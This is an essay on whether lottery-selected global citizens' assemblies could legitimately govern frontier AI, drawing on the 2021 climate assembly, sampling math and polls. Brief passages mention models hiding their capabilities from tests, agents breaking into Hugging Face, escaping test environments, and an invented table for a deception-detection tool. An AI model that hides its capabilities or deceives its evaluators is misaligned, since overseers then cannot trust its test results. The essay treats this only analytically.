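Even if everyone should have a say, some people may be owed a larger one. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her. Applied to a lottery, their view would give people who are more affected better odds of a seat. If the question were whether companies should compensate workers whom AI replaces, translators would have a stronger claim to extra places than retired people would.

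Angell and Huseby reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across different decisions. A translator could then save her votes for decisions about AI and give up her influence over fishing. This would be hard to arrange in an assembly that considers one subject and then disbands.

An equal chance of selection is easier to defend for deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept, since nearly everyone has a life to lose, than for deciding who should receive the gains. An organiser who wants to rely on equality therefore has a reason to let a forum chosen by worldwide lottery decide on risk, and to give the people most affected a larger say in compensation.

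A lottery cannot select people who have not been born. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this does not defeat the principle, because he thinks present decisions cannot affect people several generations from now. Anyone who finds that implausible will want some members or witnesses to speak for later generations, although nobody can check whether they do it well.

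### The rival principle

Many theorists would give a vote only to the people a rule binds. This all-subjected principle, which has its roots in Locke and Rousseau, holds that people are entitled to a say in a government's decisions because it can force them to obey. Congress could order Anthropic to stop a training run, but it has no such power over a teacher in Nairobi. On this view, the teacher has no claim to a vote on the order, even if the run might endanger her.

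The all-subjected principle extends the vote further than its supporters expect. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Under the principle, everyone bound by those laws would be entitled to vote on them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the most credible version of the principle, find serious problems with it, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it.

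The choice between the principles matters most for national rules. If the United States sets its own limit on training, only Americans get a vote under the all-subjected principle, while everyone gets one under the all-affected principle. If governments agreed on a worldwide limit, everyone on Earth would be subject to it, in the sense that it would apply to anyone who tried to train a model above it, so both principles would support a worldwide say. Someone who rejects Goodin's view could therefore still accept a global assembly for global rules.

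### Whom the present bodies leave out

Altman recently told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. He may be right that the benefits justify the harms, but he has no special authority to decide that for other people.

Governments are a harder case because voters can remove them, and an assembly drawn by lot doesn't give voters that remedy. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate in the US elections of November 2026, and that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Voters had found government policy far out of line with what they wanted, and they removed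 many of the people responsible. The new majority would still need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a presidential veto, and Wiblin thinks a strong AI law would struggle to get them.

Americans therefore have some influence, though it is slow and blunt. Many people elsewhere have little influence even over their own rulers. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies. At the UN, the people of an autocracy are represented only through their government.

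The premise that existing bodies leave most people out is true of the companies, and of the American and Chinese governments, which don't represent foreigners. It is less clearly true of the UN, where every state has a seat. Supporters of an assembly have to argue that a seat for a government is a poor substitute for a seat for its people, which is harder to argue about democracies such as Ireland or Brazil than about a dictatorship.

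### An equal chance compared with an equal vote

The world has about 8 billion people. In a lottery for an assembly of 1,000, each person would have a 1 in 8 million chance of a seat, ignoring age limits and refusals. Even if organisers filled two such assemblies a year for 60 years, for a total of 120,000 members, a person's lifetime chance of serving would be about 1 in 67,000.

Before the draw, each person has a 1 in 8 million chance of holding one of the assembly's 1,000 votes. Their expected share of the votes is therefore one 8-billionth, the same as in a world referendum in which everyone voted. After the draw, 1,000 people have all the power and everyone else has none, whereas in a referendum everyone keeps an equal share.

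Lotteries are a fair way to hand out something that cannot be divided, such as a single dose of a scarce drug. Political power can be divided, and elections give each voter a small share of it. The dispute over lottery representation is mainly about whether this difference matters. Defenders of the lottery answer that elections divide only the power to choose rulers and leave the power to rule with a small and unusual group. For example, a cleaner in Ohio has one vote, as a senator does, but almost no chance of being elected to the Senate.

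In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), the philosopher Cristina Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati argue that resembling people is not the same as representing them. A nurse from São Paulo who is selected by lottery may resemble other Brazilian nurses in age, income and education, but they have not asked her to speak for them, and she doesn't have to explain her vote to them. If she decides that AI companies need no limits, she has done nothing wrong as a member, even if every other nurse in Brazil disagrees.

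Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) replies by separating whether a body is democratic from whether it is legitimate. A lottery is democratic because, unlike an election, it opens power to everyone on equal terms. To be legitimate, the body also needs authorisation, which a majority of citizens could give, for example by voting to set up the lottery. The nurse's authority would then come from the voters who approved the system, and her resemblance to other nurses would only help explain why they approved it.

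Within a country, this is a good answer to Lafont and Urbinati. It is also a considerable concession, because it means the lottery alone does not confer a right to decide. The five premises show, at most, why people should authorise an assembly.

### The charge of blind deference

Lafont raised a different objection in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019). If an assembly makes binding decisions, she argues, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. A voter who dislikes her representative's record on AI can vote for a rival, but if she dislikes an assembly's rule, she can only wait for another draw, with no reason to expect that the next members will agree with her.

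Deliberation makes this problem worse. Suppose that when the invented national assembly first met, only 45% of its members supported a licence, the same share as in the country. After five weekends of hearing evidence that the public had not heard, the members voted for a licence by 82 to 18 and no longer mirrored the public. If that vote deserves more weight than the public's 45%, the reason must be that the members know more, which is also the reason people give for deferring to experts. If what counts is the members' likeness to the public, the organisers should have held the vote on the first morning, before the members heard the evidence.

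Supporters can say that the assembly's vote shows what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn. That makes the vote useful evidence, and unlike the members of an expert panel, the assembly's members began with the public's interests and values. But predicting what people would think is not the same as getting their consent. Even if a doctor knows which operation a patient would choose after a long conversation, the doctor still has to talk to the patient before operating.

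The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who defends government by lottery in *Lottocracy* (2024), thinks the critics overrate elections. He argues that most voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them meaningfully to account, so they already defer blindly to people who need donors and publicity to stay in office. He would replace a general legislature with separate lottery-selected bodies for different areas of policy, whose members would serve long enough to learn their subject.

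Guerrero is right that the power to dismiss a politician is weaker than it looks, but it still has some value. Voters who know nothing about pretraining can notice that their government has ignored a danger for two years, and Wiblin's account of November 2026 suggests that some did. Guerrero's argument lowers the standard an assembly must meet, but does not show that the assembly meets it.

*Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's later book *Politics Without Politicians*, argues that her proposals would disempower politicians but "would also, just as surely, disempower you". This is a serious objection to her plan to replace elected legislatures, because citizens would lose a vote they now have. A global AI assembly would not take a vote away from Kenyans, who have never had one over OpenAI or Congress. But it could weaken Americans' votes if it were able to overrule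 the Congress they had elected.

How blind the deference is also depends on the assembly's power. Lafont herself sees uses for citizens' assemblies, which can challenge a government's decision, alert the public to an issue or warn of one that is coming. If an assembly publishes its evidence and reasons and a government has to answer, people outside can read the exchange and make up their own minds. That removes most of her objection to an assembly that can advise, set an agenda or trigger a review, but none of her objection to one that can veto training runs.

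### Groups that last longer than an assembly

Another criticism is that lotteries leave out unions, parties, churches and campaign groups, which give people a lasting reason to bargain. Researchers on AI and democracy have concentrated on sortition and deliberation, with some funding from AI companies, and have paid much less attention to these groups. A union that loses a vote on AI this year will be back next year, so it has reason to compromise and its opponents have reason to keep their promises. Assembly members, by contrast, may never meet again after finishing their report.

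David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes an alternative, in which American doctors, patients and donors' families spent about a decade arguing over an algorithm that decides who receives a transplanted kidney. They were open about their different interests. By the end, few had everything they wanted, but most could accept the result, partly because they had come to know one another's reasons. An assembly of strangers might have chosen a better algorithm in five weekends, but it would not have created a community prepared to accept that choice.

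This is a stronger reason to connect an assembly to organised groups than to do without an assembly. Unions and patients' associations could, for instance, submit proposals and campaign for the results. But organised groups represent those who can organise, and the people whom AI might harm have no worldwide union. The kidney debate also took ten years, which is longer than anyone expects to have for frontier AI.

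### Authorising an assembly without a world electorate

Landemore's solution, a majority vote to set up the lottery, is not available globally because there is no world electorate to hold the vote and no world government to act on it. A global assembly could not vote to authorise itself without assuming the authority it was trying to obtain. Melissa Williams, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, thinks the all-affected principle does not help, because it can show that a power excludes people but not how to create a power that can bind everyone. She suggests that people in different countries who share a vulnerability, for example to climate change, could freely join together to found such an institution.

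States could also provide part of the authority. The standing global assembly that Patel and Wilson describe launched in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The elected governments among its backers can pass on some of the authority their voters gave them, but they cannot commit people in India or the United States, whose governments did not join. An assembly on AI might therefore gain authority one country at a time, as each parliament votes to let its residents take part and promises to respond to the results. The assembly would have a strong claim to speak to those countries, but a much weaker one to give orders to anyone else.

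Elected governments may still argue that they have a stronger right to decide, since millions of people voted for a senator from California, while assembly members are chosen by lottery. For rules that affect only Americans, the senator's claim is plainly stronger, but it does not extend to accepting a risk on behalf of people abroad. Likewise, the assembly's worldwide membership gives it no special right to decide how America taxes its companies. The assembly has its strongest case only on risks that cross borders, because no elected government can claim to speak for everyone exposed to them.

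Landemore has another reply to the charge of weak authority. In her August essay, she admits that a text written through chatbots, from the answers of a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, would have "limited legitimacy". But she writes that every constitutional tradition people now accept began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion.

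The history is right, but it supports her argument less than she needs. Early constitutions did wrong the women they excluded, and the later correction did not make the exclusion acceptable at the time. The correction also took 133 years. Americans drafted their constitution in 1787 and guaranteed women the vote only in 1920, after decades of campaigning by the kind of lasting movement that a lottery does not create. If an AI text got the risks badly wrong, people might not have that long to amend it.

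Her comparison does support a more modest conclusion, that an imperfect process can be worth starting if people can correct it. Organisers could therefore let a more representative assembly reopen every early decision. They should also keep an unrepresentative first round from making choices that would be hard to reverse, such as approving a model release that nobody could undo.

### How the other claimants compare

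According to Austin, any system of AI governance should at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The table compares the main claimants on these three criteria and on who authorised them.

| Claimant | Whom it represents | Who authorises it | Does it publish its reasons? | Who can remove or overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Owners, and customers to some extent | Owners, under company law | When they choose | Boards, courts and home governments |
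| Elected governments | Their own citizens | Voters | Often, with exceptions for security | Voters and courts |
| Unelected governments | Their own people, by their own account | Rulers or a ruling party | When they choose | Seldom anyone outside the leadership |
| The UN | Member states | Member states | In public debates, less so in private bargaining | Member states |
| Experts | Nobody | Whoever appoints or hires them | If their terms allow it | Whoever appoints or hires them |
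| A world referendum | Everyone who votes | Voters, if states agree to hold it | Voters need give none | Voters in a later referendum |
| A global assembly | A cross-section of the world | Nobody yet | Yes, if its rules require it | Nobody during its term, unless its rules provide for it |

A world referendum would have the strongest claim to decide, but no one could hold one. It would require a register of several billion voters and honest polling stations in 91 autocracies, whose governments have little reason to help. An assembly is partly a substitute for that referendum, so its claim is weaker.

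*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set guardrails for AI. But independent experts are hard to find. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. California has just passed two laws on evaluators, one of which sets standards for the organisations that employ them. Better contracts would make evaluators' findings more believable, but would not give them the right to decide for other people.

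An assembly does best on representation and can do well on transparency. It is weakest on authorisation and accountability. Elected governments are strong on both, but only towards their own citizens. This favours having the assembly state what risks people across the world will accept, and giving elected governments a duty to respond. The arrangement does less for people in autocracies, whose governments could ignore the assembly without losing an election. It also relies on members being hard to bribe or steer. Guerrero counts this as an advantage of lotteries, but critics dispute it.

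### Whether people outside would accept the result

Survey experiments can show whether people who did not take part in an assembly see its involvement as legitimate. Researchers describe a decision to a large sample and randomly vary who each person is told made it. Differences between the groups' answers should therefore reflect the process rather than prior opinions. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) found in *Scaling Up?* that involving a lottery-selected forum could make decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public.

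In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) report an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium on what happens when politicians reject a forum's advice. Support for the political system tended to be higher with a lottery-selected forum than when elected representatives decided alone, provided the government adopted all the forum's recommendations. When the government did not adopt them, support was lower than without a forum.

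The Belgian result should worry anyone planning a global assembly with only advisory power. If Washington and Beijing are likely to reject its advice, holding the assembly could leave people more cynical than before. Requiring governments to respond might soften the effect, because a government that gives its reasons seems less contemptuous than one that says nothing, but that result does not show whether it would.

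The experiment also differs from a global assembly on AI. Belgians were judging a process inside their own country, with a government they could blame, and they did not have to decide whether to obey a rule that cost them money or delayed a medicine they needed. An American engineer who loses her job to a training limit may feel differently about an assembly in which most members live in Asia and Africa.

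Organisers could test whether people would accept a global assembly's decisions before inviting anyone to join it. They could describe the same limit on AI training to people in the United States, China, India and Kenya, and attribute it at random to a global assembly, a national government, the UN or a group of companies. Half the descriptions would say that the limit went against the reader's own view. Those readers' answers would be the most informative, because almost anyone will accept a decision they already agree with.

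## Drawing members from the whole world

If an assembly mirrored the world's population, more than three-quarters of its members would come from Asia and Africa. There is no list of the world's 8.3 billion people from which to draw names. Organisers usually draw places first, recruit volunteers in each place, and then draw the final panel using quotas. The draws are easy to run fairly, but most problems arise during recruitment, when someone has to find strangers and persuade them to take part.

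### Choosing the places

The organiser picks places with odds proportional to their population. A city of 10 million is ten times as likely to be picked as a district of one million, but each city resident is then a tenth as likely to be chosen as each district resident, so everyone has the same overall chance.

The table applies this to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, using its projections for 2026 and treating each seat as a separate draw.

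| Country | Population (millions) | Average seats out of 100 | Chance of at least one seat out of 100 | Chance of at least one seat out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,480 | 18 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| China | 1,410 | 17 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| United States | 350 | 4 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Brazil | 214 | 2.6 | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.7 | 51% | Nearly 100% |
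| Any country of 10 million | 10 | 0.12 | 11% | 70% |
| Vanuatu | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 4% |

A country of 10 million has 0.12% of the world's people. Its chance of having no one picked in 100 draws is (1 − 0.0012)^100, or about 89%, so it would have a member in about one assembly in nine. Luck would also affect large countries. India would average 18 seats, but could easily get from 10 to 25 unless the organiser capped its total.

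An organiser could guarantee small countries a seat, as the UN does in its General Assembly, but a resident of Vanuatu would then be far more likely to be chosen than a resident of India. Having 1,000 members instead of 100 avoids most of this conflict, but pay and translation would cost roughly ten times as much.

### Recruiting people and drawing the panel

Where a country has a good address list, the organiser can send invitations by post. Elsewhere, a recruiter can start from a random point, visit every tenth home, list the adults who live there and pick one by lot. Home visits also reach people who cannot read a letter.

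The final draw then applies quotas, which make people's chances unequal. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan and colleagues, Nature, 2021) presents a method for keeping them as equal as the quotas allow.

To see the problem, suppose 100 people volunteer for 10 seats. The quotas require five women and five men, and also five people who are worried about AI and five who are not. The volunteers are 60 worried women, 30 unworried men, nine worried men and one unworried woman. Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas. One has five worried women and five unworried men. The other has four worried women, four unworried men, one worried man and the unworried woman.

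An organiser who always chose the simpler panel would meet every quota but leave ten volunteers with no chance of selection. The algorithm instead gives each possible panel a probability. It sets those probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Here, it would choose the mixed panel 65% of the time.

| Volunteers | Number | Each person's chance if the organiser always draws the simpler panel | Each person's chance under the fair algorithm |
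|---|---|---|---|
| Worried women | 60 | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| Unworried men | 30 | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| Worried men | 9 | 0% | 7.2% |
| Unworried woman | 1 | 0% | 65% |

The one unworried woman has a high chance of being chosen because every mixed panel must include her. No method could give everyone an equal 10% chance without breaking the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from ten real assemblies, and it gave volunteers considerably more equal chances than the previous standard method. By then, organisers had used the new algorithm to select more than 40 assemblies.

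A global assembly adds a quota for place, so the panel must include one person from each of 100 places and also match the world's population on age, sex and schooling. But the selection algorithm equalises chances only among people who volunteered, so anyone who refused or never met a recruiter has no chance of being selected.

### What luck and refusals do to the result

Even if everyone invited agreed to serve, a panel's opinions would differ somewhat from the world's by chance. If the world were evenly split on a question, 95% of random panels of 100 people would come within about 10 percentage points of the true figure (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)), and 95% of panels of 1,000 would come within about 3 points.

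This difference matters in a close vote. Suppose 55% of people worldwide wanted a limit on AI training. About 18% of random panels of 100 would have no majority for the limit when the members first met. With 1,000 members, fewer than one panel in 1,000 would lack that majority.

If some groups refuse invitations more often than others, the panel will be biased, and making it larger won't fix that. Suppose 40% of people are worried about AI, and 6% of them accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 invitations, 2,400 worried people and 1,800 others would volunteer, so 57% of the pool would be worried. A panel drawn at random from that pool would also be 57% worried on average, and a panel of 1,000 would usually be closer to that figure than a panel of 100.

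The danger comes from the low acceptance rate, which is 4.2% in this example. If 90% accepted, worried people could make up at most 44% of the pool (40 in 90), even if everyone who refused was unworried. At 4.2%, the pool could in principle consist entirely of one side. Quotas for age and schooling would help only to the extent that worry about AI varies with them. An organiser could set a quota for worry itself, but would need a reliable survey of how many people worldwide are worried. Organisers have tried such a quota once at a global scale, for opinions on climate change.

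### The Global Assembly of 2021

The 2021 assembly considered how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". More than 100 organisations helped run it, and its organisers wanted to influence COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the assembly using interviews, surveys, transcripts and their observations of sessions. They interviewed only 13 members and sought out people in difficult circumstances, so their interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it did. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. After a complaint about this conflict of interest, an outside assessment for her university found no case to answer.

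In July 2021, the organisers ran an algorithm that drew 100 points on the world map, weighted by population and with a cap to stop large countries from getting too many. They published the code and streamed the draw. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. Singapore, with 0.07% of the world's people, got a point, while Japan, Mexico and Vietnam got none. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands also got none, though climate change has hit them especially hard. Curato and colleagues suggest that future organisers consider guaranteeing places to the worst-affected communities.

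The organisers then looked for a "community host", usually a local civil-society group, near each point. Each host had to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. Together, the hosts found 675 people, somewhat more than planned, and a second lottery chose one from each place.

The final panel closely matched the world's population on the traits the organisers had measured. Half the members were women. About 32% had never gone to school or had left before they were 12, almost exactly the world share. People who had stayed in education until at least age 20 were slightly overrepresented, at 21% of members compared with 16% of the population.

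But each point on the map stood for about 80 million people. The host narrowed these to about seven candidates, and the lottery only picked one of the seven. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, yet some members knew their host from a language course or from working together, and others called the host a friend. Hosts had reasons for ignoring the rule. Covid lockdowns prevented many of them from knocking on doors, and some lived far from the point they were supposed to represent. One host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers, so looked for candidates among friends and relatives.

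The panel therefore probably had too many people with connections to campaign groups and charities, and the organisers had no quota for such connections. In an assembly on AI, this could bias the result if campaign groups recruited the members and the people they knew shared their distrust of technology companies.

The organisers did have a quota for opinions on climate change. They asked candidates whether they thought it was a global crisis, and 32% of the chosen members had said no, close to the 33% in a UN survey. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. Many members they interviewed felt that, when they were recruited, they had known too little about climate change to answer meaningfully. Others may have supported action but disliked the word "crisis", or kept their doubts to themselves. Someone who has never heard of frontier AI would find a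 question about its pace even harder, so a quota based on the answers might balance little more than guesses.

Keeping the members was easier than finding them. According to the organisers' own report, Global Assembly (2022), 99 of the planned 100 took part and 98 stayed to the end. They met for 68 hours between October and December, mostly in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones. They spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% of them needed a translator. Each member received $600, a total of just under $60,000, excluding the costs of translation, facilitation and staff.

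The members wrote a People's Declaration, presented a first version at COP26 on 1 November and approved the final text by majority vote in December. It called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement, include a right to a healthy environment in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and legally protect nature from ecocide, meaning its severe destruction.

Curato and colleagues concluded that members learned a great deal but argued little. Many treated the facilitator as a teacher and the other members as classmates. Politeness also held people back. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island, but said nothing for fear of offending a Chinese member of the group. Members chose the most ambitious path for cutting emissions without discussing the trade-offs in any depth. This reluctance to disagree could do more damage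 in an AI assembly, where Chinese and American members would discuss together what each country should give up.

The assembly had little influence on policy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed it, and it featured in seven events around COP26. But no government or UN body had promised to consider its conclusions, and the declaration members presented in Glasgow was an interim draft. The advisory committee had also chosen a broad question because some of its experts thought citizens could offer moral guidance but not detailed policy. The resulting declaration was too general for negotiators to use. Still, 97% of the members who answered the survey called the experience very or quite valuable, and several members became environmental activists.

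Some failures were administrative. Payments arrived late, a few members did not receive the money they were owed, and one host did not know who was in charge. The assembly had no independent board to hear complaints. Six of the ten people in its central team lived in Europe, while 85% of the members came from poorer regions. A future organiser could fix these problems with more money and time, but recruitment through personal contacts would be much harder to fix.

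### A permanent successor

In *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Mellier and Wilson (2023), two of the organisers, argued for making the format permanent so that people around the world could take part in long-term decisions on climate. They also accepted, as Curato and colleagues report, that the 2021 assembly probably had a limited effect on the negotiations.

The standing assembly launched in 2024 had governments behind it from the start, whereas the 2021 organisers had begun without backing from any institution. Its first target was COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. Patel and Wilson, who were both helping to run it, reported that its design incorporated proposals for a firmer link to official institutions, deliberation on a much larger scale, and ties with popular movements.

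In 2021, anyone could hold a local "community assembly" using the same materials as the 100 members, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries did so. The organisers say they want a permanent assembly in which more than 10 million people take part every year by 2030. Larger numbers could make the assembly better known. But local meetings attract people who already care about the subject, because attendance is voluntary, so ten million volunteers could represent the world less well than 100 people drawn by lot.

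AI was part of the plan from early on. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* announced a July 2024 workshop in Oxford on which AI issues such an assembly might take up, which international bodies it could try to influence, and how to connect local, regional and global discussions. By March 2025, Patel and Wilson expected the assembly to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. It is unclear whether it did, and Landemore and Tang were still calling for a global assembly on AI that September.

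Government backing gives an assembly someone to report to, but it does not help a host in a dangerous city recruit a stranger.

### People who are hard to include

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet. They would hold about 26 seats in an assembly of 100 proportional to the world's population. Landemore's plan for a first consultation through chatbots would miss almost all of them, and an online assembly can include them only by providing internet access.

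The 2021 hosts did this with borrowed generators, data allowances and offices kept open late at night. It worked well enough to keep people in the assembly, but the burden was very uneven. Some members joined from a laptop in their kitchen, while a woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then travelled back for a night shift in a restaurant. In one conflict zone, a member asked the translator to come to their home to avoid breaking the curfew. Evening sessions suit people with office jobs but can be dangerous for women who have to travel. Curato and colleagues recommend designing the whole process around the members with the worst conditions and simplest equipment.

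Members who cannot read need help with the materials as well as a good connection. A host can read the materials aloud and explain them, as some did in 2021, but the member then depends on the host for both the facts and their interpretation. A host who strongly opposed AI could influence a member without meaning to. Recorded audio in the member's own language would reduce this dependence, as would a second helper who did not choose the member.

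The 2021 assembly used English as its common language, and some translators compressed long personal stories into a single sentence. One member from South Asia, who understood Hindi, heard a translator give a different opinion from the one the speaker had expressed. English speakers also seemed to dominate some discussions. Groups that share a language would need less translation, but most members of each group would come from the same part of the world. Organisers could use these groups for learning and mixed-language groups for debate, and have independent translators check a sample of the recordings.

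Equal pay is hard to get right. For 68 hours of meetings, $600 is about $8.80 an hour, which many Americans would turn down. For someone who earns $10 a day, it is two months' income. Some members in war zones or places with poor connections had to spend it on safe rooms and equipment, so they earned less than people who took part from home. Paying these costs separately would be fairer. High pay can also let hosts hand out seats as favours, which is another reason to stop them from recruiting their friends.

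### Members from authoritarian states

A world panel that left out people in autocracies would not represent the world, and it would exclude China, one of the two countries whose restraint in developing AI matters most. But a member from an autocracy may not be free to say what they think, particularly about a technology their government considers strategic.

In 2021, hosts in authoritarian states found it difficult to approach random people about an online political event. Some regional organisers took legal advice on how to pay hosts, because official approval for such online activities takes at least a year. Many members also joined from rooms they shared with relatives, so they could not count on privacy. Climate was a fairly safe subject, since governments everywhere say they want to limit warming. It would be much riskier for 17 Chinese members to be asked whether their country should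 slow down its AI companies.

A secret ballot gives some protection, because an official who cannot check how a member voted has less power to punish or reward the vote. It gives much less if the member votes on a phone at home with the official standing beside them. The organisers could use pseudonyms and publish arguments without saying who made them, although the host would still know the member's identity. Meeting in another country would let members vote in private, but they would need permission to travel and would have to go home afterwards.

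If China allowed recruitment only from a list it had approved, the organiser would have to decide whether biased members were better than none. In an assembly that needs 75 votes out of 100 to pass a resolution, 26 members can block one, so 17 members from China who voted together would need only nine allies.

If China forbade recruitment, the organiser could leave the 17 seats empty or give them to Chinese people living abroad. Emigrants can speak more freely, but they differ from people in China in education, income and often politics, and Beijing would not accept them as representing its public. Dividing the seats among other countries would be worse, because it would hide China's absence and raise India's share from 18% to about 21%. Leaving the seats empty would at least make it obvious who is missing. But the assembly could then no longer provide testimony that both Washington and Beijing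 believe, so the plan to use it that way depends on China's consent.

### Whether the world would vote to slow down

Campaigners for an assembly often write as though the public would choose restraint if asked. Their best evidence is the five American polls that Hendrix collected.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
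| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

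Most Americans are uneasy in all the polls, but the share who want companies to act varies. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about that within days of each other, and their results were 22 points apart, far more than their margins of error could explain. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which to start again. News between the two polls may account for some of the gap. Even so, whoever writes an assembly's question could probably change the result more than the random selection of its members would.

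Americans would hold only four seats, however, and even at Quinnipiac's figure, about three of them would favour a slowdown. The other 96 members would decide the vote, and surveys suggest that people in their countries often view AI more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across the 25 countries.

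These surveys do not show that the world would vote against a slowdown. The pollsters asked about AI in everyday life, and someone who likes a translation app may still want strict limits on the next generation of models. Both surveys also came before agents broke into Hugging Face. Ipsos's respondents in China and Indonesia were more urban and better educated than their countries' populations, whereas an assembly would also include farmers who have never used a chatbot. But given these surveys, there is no reason to assume American opinion is typical.

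Much would depend on members from countries that American pollsters never reach, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70% of 15 members from rich democracies want a slowdown, but only 30% of the 35 members from India and China do. Those two groups would supply about 21 votes, so a bare majority of 51 would need 30 of the other 50 members, from places such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil. Under a 75-vote rule, the slowdown would fail even if all 50 supported it.

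Members' views would also change during the assembly. Evidence about loss of control might frighten people who had thought of AI only as a useful tool. A doctor from a country with few hospitals might persuade others that delay would lead to more deaths. Members of the 2021 assembly chose the most ambitious climate path without examining the costs, and either the doubters among them stayed quiet or there were none. An AI assembly could vote for a slowdown in the same way, and its vote would then be poor evidence of what the world wants.

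Campaigners who want an assembly mainly because they expect it to slow AI down are therefore taking a considerable risk, since the Indian and Chinese members might vote to continue development. Those who would reject the assembly's decision in that case would do better to lobby governments directly.

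## Preparing ordinary people for technical questions

If recruitment goes well, an assembly of 100 people from 100 places could include a farmer from Bihar and a bus driver from Lagos who have never written code. They would have to decide how much testing a company must do before it trains a stronger model.

### The case against lay judgement

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to important decisions made incompetently. He compares voters to a criminal jury. If jurors convicted a man without following the evidence, nobody would think he belonged in prison just because the court had picked them fairly. An assembly on frontier AI would make decisions affecting billions of people. On Brennan's principle, they could demand competent members even if the lottery was fair.

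A few weekends of instruction may not make anyone competent to judge technical questions about frontier AI. To judge whether tests show that a company controls its model, for example, members have to know what the tests can miss and whether a capable model could hide what it can do. Engineers spend years on these questions and still disagree. Members can defer to specialists when they agree, but when specialists disagree, members have to choose between them and may pick whoever is most confident or has the best analogy.

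Assembly members will also have to do without some of the evidence. Companies keep their training methods secret, and governments won't reveal what their spies know about foreign laboratories. Nobody should publish a working method for breaking out of a test environment. In the worst case, members would have to settle a dispute without understanding it or seeing the relevant evidence.

Politicians don't understand machine learning either, as supporters often reply, but members of Congress have staff, serve for years and can get secret briefings. A farmer who attends an assembly for five weekends has none of these unless the organisers provide a substitute.

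### Judgements about risk inside the facts

A better reply is to divide the work, so that AI evaluators estimate the risks and assembly members decide which ones are worth taking. But this division fails when experts have to make a judgement about risk before they can report a fact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators have a tool that scores models for deception based on their internal activity, and they test it on 100 models trained to deceive and 100 honest ones. They have to choose the score above which they will call a model deceptive.

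| Cutoff | Deceptive models the tool misses | Honest models it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| High | 20 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

A company's new model then scores between the two cutoffs. Evaluators who chose the high cutoff will report no sign of deception, while those who chose the low one will report a warning. Neither group has made a mistake, but whoever chose the cutoff has already decided whether it is worse to release a deceptive model or to delay an honest one, which was supposed to be the members' decision. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and Richard Rudner gave a classic statement of it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

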